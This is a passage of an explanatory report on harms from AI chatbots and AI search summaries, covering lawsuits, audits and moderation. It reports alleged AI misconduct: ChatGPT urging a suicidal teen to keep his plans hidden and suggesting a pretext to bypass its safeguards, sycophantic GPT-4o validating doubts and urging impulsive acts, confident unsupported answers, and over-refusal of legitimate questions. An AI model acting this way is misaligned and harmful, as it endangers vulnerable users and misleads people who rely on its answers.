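If the figures are right, detection worked well enough to reveal the trend, and the failure was in how OpenAI responded. The last photograph Raine uploaded supposedly scored 0% for risk, although months of messages would have made its meaning plain. A system that scores each item separately can miss what someone reading the whole conversation would see immediately. The complaint does not make clear whether all of these scores come from OpenAI's live records or some come from running its moderation software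 on the chats afterwards, but OpenAI's internal logs should show which.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. The count is weak evidence that the chatbot encouraged him, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that it had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users to bypass safeguards. Like the parents' allegations, these are one side's claims, and some of them are compatible with the parents' account, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation that prompted it to do so. The parents also allege that ChatGPT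 itself suggested the pretext their son used to bypass the safeguards.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more such suits in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and two by adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The lawyers say that Habib had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. They expect the suits to join a group of cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court is handling together.

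No ruling in these suits has yet established that a chatbot caused a death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in an earlier case, against the companion service Character.AI, let most of the family's claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no finding about what caused the death.

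### Sycophancy and long conversations

Several of these complaints describe a chatbot that agreed too readily. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy, and it can come from training on people's ratings of replies. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human raters, and the automatic graders that developers train on such ratings, sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

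On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that these changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

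The update had looked good in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. User ratings were a poor guide because they helped to cause the fault and then made the faulty model look successful.

This one update does not explain the cases above. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it. Winters's worst weeks came after OpenAI had withdrawn it, and Wan's conversations about her seizure drug took place the following year. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, it was the ordinary sycophancy of GPT-4o or of other versions. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* calls GPT-4o "notoriously sycophantic".

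The length of the conversations is another possible explanation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, not Raine's chats in particular.

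One likely reason is that, after several hundred messages, most of the text the model is continuing is the conversation itself, including its own earlier replies. If those replies were intimate and agreeable, the next one is likely to be similar. ChatGPT can also carry facts about a user from one chat to the next. Winters's lawyers say it had stored his belief in "trusting God more", which may help explain why it brought religion into its advice about his dizziness.

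### How many people, and what to do about them

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the totals a lot.

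In the same document, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, which suggests that developers can reduce the weakness it admitted in August. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is.

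The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raine family wants OpenAI to verify users' ages and automatically end conversations when methods of self-harm come up. Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from supplying dangerous information. It may also leave someone alone in a crisis, and users who expect to be cut off may hide what they feel. A provider could instead have the chatbot withhold the information, keep talking and try to bring in another person.

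Before bringing in another person, a company must decide which users are at risk, which is hard because so few are. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the 1.2 million users at risk and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. Each week it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. No company could have trained staff investigate them all properly, and sending police to millions of homes would itself do harm. Repeated signs over weeks should be much more reliable than a single message, so the alleged pattern of flags in Raine's chats is important. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if staff who review a flagged chat see signs of acute distress. These controls help only if the parent and child have linked their accounts.

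### Did the chatbot make the difference?

A death after a conversation with a chatbot does not show that the conversation caused it. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of humanity, faced the average risk, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. But even small effects matter with this many users, because raising or lowering their risk by 1% would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year.

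Judging a single case means working out what the person would probably have done if the chatbot had answered differently. The chat logs contain some clues, but lawyers chose most of the extracts the public has seen.

| Case | Suggests that the chatbot mattered | Suggests another cause, or leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wan | She expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times, by the New York Times's count | She proposed the reduction herself, under pressure to find work |
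| Winters | People around him urged him to see a doctor, and he says the chatbot persuaded him not to | Paramedics had told him in June that he seemed stable, and dizziness made it hard for him to move anyway |
| Raine | He wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden | He wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11 |

Wan's case looks the strongest of the three on this point. She voiced her worry 158 times, so she had not made up her mind, and each message gave the chatbot another chance to tell her plainly to call her neurologist. According to the newspaper's analysis, it sometimes suggested getting medical advice, but in many conversations it did not. If the lawyers are right that the level of the drug in her blood was low, that connects the chatbot's advice to a known danger. The link is strong but not certain, because people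 with severe epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medicine.

Winters's doctors thought that lack of movement had probably caused his clots, which supports his complaint about the recliner. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the clots may have started forming before the chatbot told him to rest, and a hospital visit in June might have found them in time. His claim about delayed care would then be stronger than his claim about the advice to keep still.

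Raine was already at risk, but that does not mean the chatbot was not responsible either. Vulnerable people are the most likely to be affected by what a confidant says, for better or worse. The exchange in which he wanted someone to stop him is powerful evidence if the rest of the log is consistent with it, because it suggests he was still open to rescue.

Single cases cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good overall. Providers could learn more by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing what happens to them with what happens to the rest. Tracking deaths or hospital admissions would require links to medical records, which raises obvious privacy and consent problems. But even comparing how often users in each group later contacted a helpline would be better than counting lawsuits.

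Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help people with mental health symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either Therabot, a chatbot built for the purpose, or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among Therabot users with depression, a clearly larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But researchers monitored the conversations and were ready to step in, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot. The waiting list was also a weak comparison, since almost any attention may help more than none.

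Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may be wrong about the cause, and people the app had harmed may have stopped using it before the survey. Their accounts still deserve some weight, because someone a chatbot talks out of suicide has no reason to sue and will seldom appear in an incident database.

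## Errors in AI-generated search summaries

AI search summaries appear whether or not the user wants them, unlike chatbots, which people choose to consult. Xu and colleagues point out that some readers may not realise a machine wrote the summary. Many errors in these summaries are trivial, such as a wrong date or the wrong name for a river. More serious errors have concerned a child's head injury and a musician's supposed criminal record.

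Errors can enter at several points. The search system may retrieve an unreliable page, or a reliable page about the wrong person. The model may misstate a page's content or add a claim the page doesn't contain. The links beside the text may lead to pages that don't support it. Better sources would prevent only some of these errors. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of a summary's sources had little to do with how faithfully the summary reflected them.

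### Satire, jokes and planted pages

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within days users were sharing absurd ones. One answered "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question. Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explained both the summary about eating rocks and the glue suggestion. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, and almost no serious page discussed it. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, which the search system found and the model summarised faithfully. Google calls a topic with little good material a "data void". The rock summary was false but grounded, meaning that the linked page supported it. Google attributed errors like the glue suggestion to sarcastic or joking posts on discussion forums.

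The company also said that some screenshots were faked, including those of summaries about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire, reducing the use of forum posts that might mislead, and trying to detect nonsensical questions that should get no summary. It reported that summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene material and does not count factual errors such as wrong dates.

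At least one other Google product later treated satire as fact. In June 2025, Radio France asked the Gemini chatbot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and the answer quoted a lewd joke from a comedy segment as evidence. The exchange appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

Anyone can also plant a false page. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post claiming he had won a fictional hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, quotes Google's reply that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

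That defence is fair for the hot dog and rock examples but much weaker for searches on the names of private people and small firms. Few people search for any one of these names and few pages describe them, so a single planted or misread page can determine the whole summary. Those few searches may include one by a customer or employer, so an error can still harm the person or firm.

### Two people with one surname

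In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax confronted the well-known Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with an AI Overview about him and cancelled his concert, according to a Canadian Press report that CKOM carried the following May. MacIsaac says the summary contained false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He believes the details came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly.

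105.9 The Region (2026) reported that MacIsaac ended his $1.5 million lawsuit against Google on 29 July, before any court had tested his claims. The cancellation and apology are good evidence that the summary existed and was false. The explanation for the summary is MacIsaac's own, though Google Canada said in December that it uses cases where its systems misinterpret web pages to improve those systems. Publishers in Munich have also gone to court over the separate question of whether a company is legally responsible for such a summary.

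If MacIsaac is right about the cause, every article behind the summary may have been accurate. Someone reading them would probably notice a different first name or a photograph of a stranger, but a model that combines passages from several pages can attribute facts about one person to another. This kind of error is also hard to catch automatically, because a checker that only searches the linked articles for the convictions will find them there.

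### Claims that go beyond the page

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google that September. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. This advice is familiar, so the model may have learned it in training and added it to what it retrieved.

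Other summaries distort a page that does address the subject. Xu and colleagues found one stating that Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission in April 2026, orbits the Moon, although the cited reports said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google, when asked about a river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

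Small changes in wording can matter more in answers about the law. The EBU study includes a Gemini answer that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes. The law banned their sale and supply, so it applied to shopkeepers, not their customers.

These cases count against Google's argument that its summaries generally do not hallucinate. Retrieval gives the model better source material but does not prevent it from making claims that the material doesn't support.

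### Outdated pages

When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, the answer mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. The article was accurate when it was published, but its present-tense wording still makes the trial sound current. Unless the system checks the date, a page nearly twenty years old can seem as relevant as a recent one.

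The model's own training data can be out of date too. In May 2025, EBU members asked who the pope was, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Gemini also described Donald Trump's second term as only a possibility, although it had retrieved and cited a White House page with the correct information.

Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, encountered a similar error in late 2025. He had seen a headline about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." The Star reports that a Daily Mail article headed "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared directly beneath it.

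### Links that do not support the claim

Google's AI-generated summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The summary linked to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs without an opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who opened all three pages would still not have known which year was correct.

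An AI-generated summary can also contradict a source that Google links to. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which listed him, but said in its summary that there was no record of his induction.

The links in a summary may not show where its answer came from, although readers may assume they do. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a summary's statements matched its sources and how well the summary scored against marking schemes written by doctors (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Summaries without links scored about as well as those with them.

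The study offers several possible explanations. Some web pages may be out of date or contradict the doctors. The model may answer mostly from its training and make little use of the pages, or the system may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. In the last two cases, a link would be a suggestion for further reading rather than a record of the evidence behind the answer. The study does not establish which explanation is right, though a comparison with Gemini's answers to the same questions without web search would help.

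About 9% of the health summaries had no links, and the share rose to nearly 18% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk. Long questions explain part of this. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, about 6% of summaries had no links, and the summaries without links were less concentrated in the high-risk group.

### The Guardian's findings on liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of Google's health summaries were misleading. People who searched for the normal range of liver blood tests got figures without essential context such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Figures that are correct for many people could still be dangerous, because someone who searches for a normal range has probably just received a test result. A patient with liver disease might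 wrongly conclude that their result was fine and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google then removed the summaries for two searches about normal ranges, one for "liver blood tests" and the other for "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removals. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* notes that slightly reworded versions of the searches could still produce a summary. Google would not discuss individual removals, but said it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

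After the errors of 2024, Google wrote that it doesn't just fix queries one by one but works on changes that help with broad sets of them. Removing two phrases looks like the kind of repair it had said was not enough. The removal may have been a stopgap while engineers worked on something broader, and blocking a dangerous summary quickly is better than leaving it up, but patients with the same worry will phrase it in dozens of ways.

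In September, Google still showed summaries for 96.4% of the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked. For 2,065 of the summaries, doctors had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, and 22% of those summaries contained such a claim. Results were much better for conversations that called for an emergency referral, where about 95% of 413 summaries advised seeking care with suitable urgency. An AI model graded the summaries, but in a separate sample it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another.

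### More often correct, less often supported

The best-known estimate of how often the summaries are wrong comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them for the New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and the same number in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

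If a search produced no summary, Oumi's software tried again several times. When a summary appeared, the software took a screenshot, converted the image to text and collected the linked pages. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the summary matched the benchmark's answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the linked pages supported each sentence. The company also checked results by hand.

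The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two results gives the shares of all answers:

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54% | 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 0.85 × 0.37 ≈ 31% | 0.91 × 0.56 ≈ 51% |
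| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

The upgrade therefore helped people who believe the summary without checking it, because fewer of them got a wrong answer. People who check the links were worse off, because the share of all answers that were both right and fully supported by their links fell from slightly more than half in October to two in five by February.

"Fully supported" is a demanding standard because a single unsupported sentence is enough for a summary to fail. If Gemini 3 wrote longer summaries, more of them would fail even if each sentence were as well supported as before. "Correct" is a looser standard because it concerns only the fact in the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong.

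### Google's objections

Google told the New York Times that the analysis had "serious holes". It argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI system had graded another, and that the questions do not resemble what people search for.

Errors in the SimpleQA benchmark could matter a good deal now that the measured error rate is only 9%. If 3% of the benchmark's answers were wrong and Google's summaries got all those questions right, a third of the measured errors would be the benchmark's mistakes. But the same mistakes were present in both rounds, so they can't explain the improvement in accuracy from 85% to 91%. They also have little bearing on whether the linked pages support a summary.

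The objection to AI grading is stronger for the links than for the answers, because checking a date against a known date is easy, while deciding whether a long web page supports a sentence takes judgement. Agnoli and colleagues compared a public version of HallOumi with people on 100 statements. The people found support for 67 and the software for 54. If HallOumi++ is similarly strict, the true share of correct answers without full support was probably below 56%. But it would have been just as strict in October, so the rise from 37% to 56% is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

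Google's strongest objection is to the choice of questions. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that SimpleQA includes only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Ordinary searches should be easier on average. Oumi's repeated attempts to get a summary may also have produced some that a typical user would not have seen, since Google says it shows summaries only when it has high confidence in their quality.

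Yet the benchmark is easier than real life in other ways, because each question has one indisputable answer that does not change over time. That excludes breaking news, questions with a false premise, and questions like the one about liver tests, where the right answer depends on who is asking. So the 9% could be too high or too low for ordinary use. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called this objection "somewhat valid" but said that tests by outsiders are crucial to avoid conflicts of interest.

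Google has the real searches, so it could settle much of the argument by having independent experts check the summaries for a random sample and publishing the results. In a 2024 post, it said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above search results, but it gave no accuracy figure for either. In a test Google published, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time on its own. Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search, and Oumi's figure of 9% is consistent with that claim.

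### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The New York Times article included an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of the hourly total is about 51 million.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every search shows a summary. In the trending searches Xu and colleagues ran, summaries appeared for 13.7% overall, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. In *Google AI Overviews*, Chandler (2026) assumed that 50% of searches show a summary and estimated about 225 billion wrong summaries a year.

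It also assumes that summaries are wrong as often for real searches as for SimpleQA questions. Nobody outside Google knows the real rate, so the table below adds 3% purely for illustration.

| Share of searches that show a summary | Wrong summaries an hour if 9% are wrong | If 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the headline | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50%, as Chandler assumed | 26 million | 9 million |
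| 13.7%, as in the trending searches | 7 million | 2 million |

The trending searches are not typical either, since more than half were about sport. If summaries are mostly right on popular questions and mostly wrong on obscure ones, the error rate per search will be lower than the error rate per distinct question. Only Google knows how its searches divide between popular and obscure questions.

The headline figure is therefore too high if 9% is the right error rate, and probably several times too high if ordinary searches are also easier than the benchmark. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 50 million wrong summaries a day. But any service this large will produce huge totals, so the total alone cannot show whether the summaries are better or worse than what they replaced.

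### Why other audits found different rates

Two well-known studies of AI search and news found much higher error rates than Oumi did, but they tested chatbots and AI search tools that can search the web, not AI Overviews.

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools an extract from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

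Tracing an extract to its source is an unusual task, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often the same tools would be wrong about a fact such as the height of a mountain. It is still good evidence of unjustified confidence, because a tool that could not find an article should have reported that.

For a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. On accuracy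 alone, all four assistants had significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The questions varied widely in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of those about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar. The broadcasters also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most users would not do. They were judging products that compete with them for audiences, though the report prints many examples that readers can assess.

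The BBC had run a similar study about six months earlier. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The earlier round mostly used paid versions, so better subscriptions probably don't explain the improvement. But the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and their methods differed slightly.

Placed side by side, the audits measure quite different things:

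| Audit | Material | What counts as a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Google summaries for trending searches | A claim that the linked pages contradict, disagree about or do not address | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Google summaries for health questions | A cited statement that its sources do not support | About 43% of cited statements |
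| Oumi, February 2026 | Google summaries for SimpleQA questions | A wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| Oumi, February 2026 | The correct answers from the same test | Links that do not fully support the answer | 56% of correct answers |
| EBU, mid-2025 | Four chatbots' answers about the news | A significant problem of any kind | 45% of answers |
| Columbia Journalism Review, February 2025 | Eight tools' attempts to identify news articles | An incorrect identification | Over 60% of queries |

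Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of individual claims, while Oumi's 56% is a share of whole answers, which explains part of the gap. A typical summary in Xu and colleagues' sample contained about 12 claims, and 58% of the summaries had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to Oumi's figure, although the two audits used different questions and judges.

The two academic audits still differ widely on health. Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of claims in health summaries, the highest share for any subject, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated about 57%, with a plausible range of 45 to 69%. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions, and suggest that this may be one reason for the gap. But in their uncorrected data, support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, so difficulty probably explains a small part of the gap.

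The scoring rules look more important. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the summary supported it, even loosely. Agnoli and colleagues tested each cited statement with a stricter judge, then corrected for some of that strictness. Xu and colleagues also had only 74 health summaries, from trending searches.

Some apparent errors come from the audits. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, largely because many of those searches were for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time their software collected the linked pages. The software also could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to about 5%.

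### Would ordinary search results have been better?

The Decoder notes that Oumi's analysis did not test whether users would have found better answers without the summaries. Ordinary search results also contain errors, and people misread them, so showing that a summary was wrong is not enough to show that it did harm.

In some cases, ordinary search results were clearly more useful than the AI answer. Punwasi would have been better served by the headline beneath the summary. The Tow Center used only extracts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so users could have found the sources that the AI tools mostly failed to identify. That choice also favoured ordinary search, because it excluded any extract whose source Google did not find.

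Evidence on the quality of sources is mixed. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI health summaries with the top five ordinary search results. The ordinary results scored higher on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a qualified author or reputable institution was responsible for the page, with no clear difference on the other two. The ordinary results also included more pages from hospitals and governments, while the summaries relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. However, the differences were small.

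Xu and colleagues found that whether AI summaries draw on more credible sources than the ordinary search results depends on how far down the page a person reads. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sources cited in summaries averaged 0.73 and everything on the first page of results averaged 0.61. The top result alone averaged 0.78 for the same searches, so someone who opens only the first link or two would tend to see slightly more credible sites than the summary cites. Reading further down would turn up many more social media posts, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the summaries' citations.

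Even when a search returns a credible source, the user has to open the page, find the relevant passage and understand it, and some will give up or misread it. A summary can save that effort, and for a simple fact that doesn't change, an answer that is right nine times in ten may well be better than a hurried look through several pages. Google says that people are more satisfied with their results when they see AI Overviews, but a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found no such improvement. Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether people learned the correct answer.

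Ordinary search results seem safer than AI summaries for recent events and personal medical questions. A news headline usually comes with a date, and a hospital's page about liver tests can explain who the normal range applies to. A summary leaves out much of that context to save space, and the reader may not know that anything is missing.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give people the same questions, randomly show half of them the results page with a summary and the other half the page without one, and grade their answers. The test should include questions that the summary gets wrong, in the same proportion as in real searches, and finding that proportion again requires Google's data. It should also record how long people take, because saving time might justify a small loss of accuracy for a football score but not for a drug dose.

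## What it means to moderate a generated answer

A social network can delete a dangerous post and ban the person who wrote it, but these steps do little about a dangerous answer from a chatbot. By the time anyone complains, the user has usually read the answer, and the model can write something similar for the next person who asks.

Users write the posts on a social network, but a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own system. A user's question influences the answer, and a determined user can practically dictate it, as the prankster did with the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot, but the system still produces the words. Banning someone from a chatbot therefore stops that person from reading its answers without removing their source, as banning the author of a post would.

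Thousands of people may see a post, and any of them can report it, but a chatbot's answer may reach only one person, who may not report it because they believe it or wanted exactly that answer.

The provider has a big advantage because it can act before anyone sees the answer. Social networks also check some uploads in advance, but they don't control how their users write. A chatbot provider chooses the model, its instructions and any checks between the model and the screen. But chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the whole answer slows the service down, and one that doesn't wait may have to withdraw text the user has already read.

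### The layers of moderation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the moderation layers a large provider uses, although it is about violence, not wrong answers. The earliest layer is training, which the developer controls. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It also wants to allow historical and educational discussion of violence, so the model may answer but leave out operational detail.

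Training affects every product built on the model, but it works only if the model detects the danger. A question about whether an employer may take a cut of tips looks harmless, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will answer it, rightly or wrongly. Providers design most of the later layers mainly to catch dangerous subjects and misuse, so these layers also do little about a confident mistake on an ordinary subject.

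The deployer adds the system prompt. Fell Outdoor, the invented camping shop, could use it to tell its bot to warn customers never to light a stove inside a tent. Writing that instruction takes a minute, and the shop knows its products better than the developer does. But the shop has to anticipate the danger, and the model may not follow the instruction.

Usage policies are rules for the people who use a product. OpenAI's policies, for example, forbid using its products for threats, harassment or weapons development, among other things. These rules prevent misuse only when training, a filter or an employee enforces them.

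Filters are separate programs that check questions, answers or both. Some are classifiers that score text for signs of a forbidden subject. Others look for listed words or compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the reply, and bans people only for egregious behaviour. The provider controls these filters, and a deployer can add its own. Filters tend to miss meaning that depends on earlier messages or on facts outside the chat, such as whether "I know where she parks" comes from a stalker or a helpful colleague.

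A search company can also turn off AI summaries for certain searches. Users lose fairly little, because they still get the ordinary results. This precaution fails when people word the search differently or when nobody at the company has realised that a subject is risky.

Human reviewers can consider context that filters miss. OpenAI's reviewers examine the conversation around flagged content and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it to someone more senior. They rely on filters and complaints to find cases, so they will probably never see a dangerous conversation that triggered neither.

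Complaints can reveal problems that no filter was designed to detect. But people harmed by someone else's chat, such as a rejected tenant, cannot report it. People who do complain may not learn the result. On its *UK Online Safety Act* page, OpenAI gives a target of 10 business days for reviewing complaints and promises a follow-up only if it needs more information or has more to share. In *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a page last updated in July 2026, it offers to tell people whether their report led to action, "as appropriate".

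The provider can also suspend an account, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. A ban may stop someone who is misusing the chatbot, but it does not prevent the chatbot from giving other users the same wrong answer. The last layer is outside help, which ranges from showing a helpline number to alerting a relative or the police.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that flags 95% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones will catch 950 dangerous conversations and miss 50. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 flags will be correct.

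As with the detector for suicide risk, most alarms are false because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Human reviewers could sort the alarms, which at five minutes each would take about 900 hours, or a working week for 23 people.

The company could instead change the threshold, the score at which the filter raises an alarm. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might change.

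| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 80%, flags 0.1% of the rest | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |
| Middle: catches 95%, flags 1% of the rest | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Strict: catches 99%, flags 5% of the rest | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about 60 false alarms for each extra dangerous conversation caught, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one adds 999. We can't tell from statistics whether either change is worth making, because that depends on how bad a missed case is and what happens to people when the alarm is false.

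If an alarm only adds a helpline number to the reply, 999 false alarms seem acceptable for a chance to save a life. If it blocks the reply, 999 people don't get an answer they were entitled to. If it sends the police, even the lenient setting is unacceptable, since more than half of the visits would be to people who posed no danger.

Blocking replies leads to over-refusal, which often affects people with good reasons for asking. A nurse who wants to know how much paracetamol is dangerous may use the same words as someone planning an overdose. New York's chatbot for businesses had a milder version of the problem when it declined to discuss business licences.

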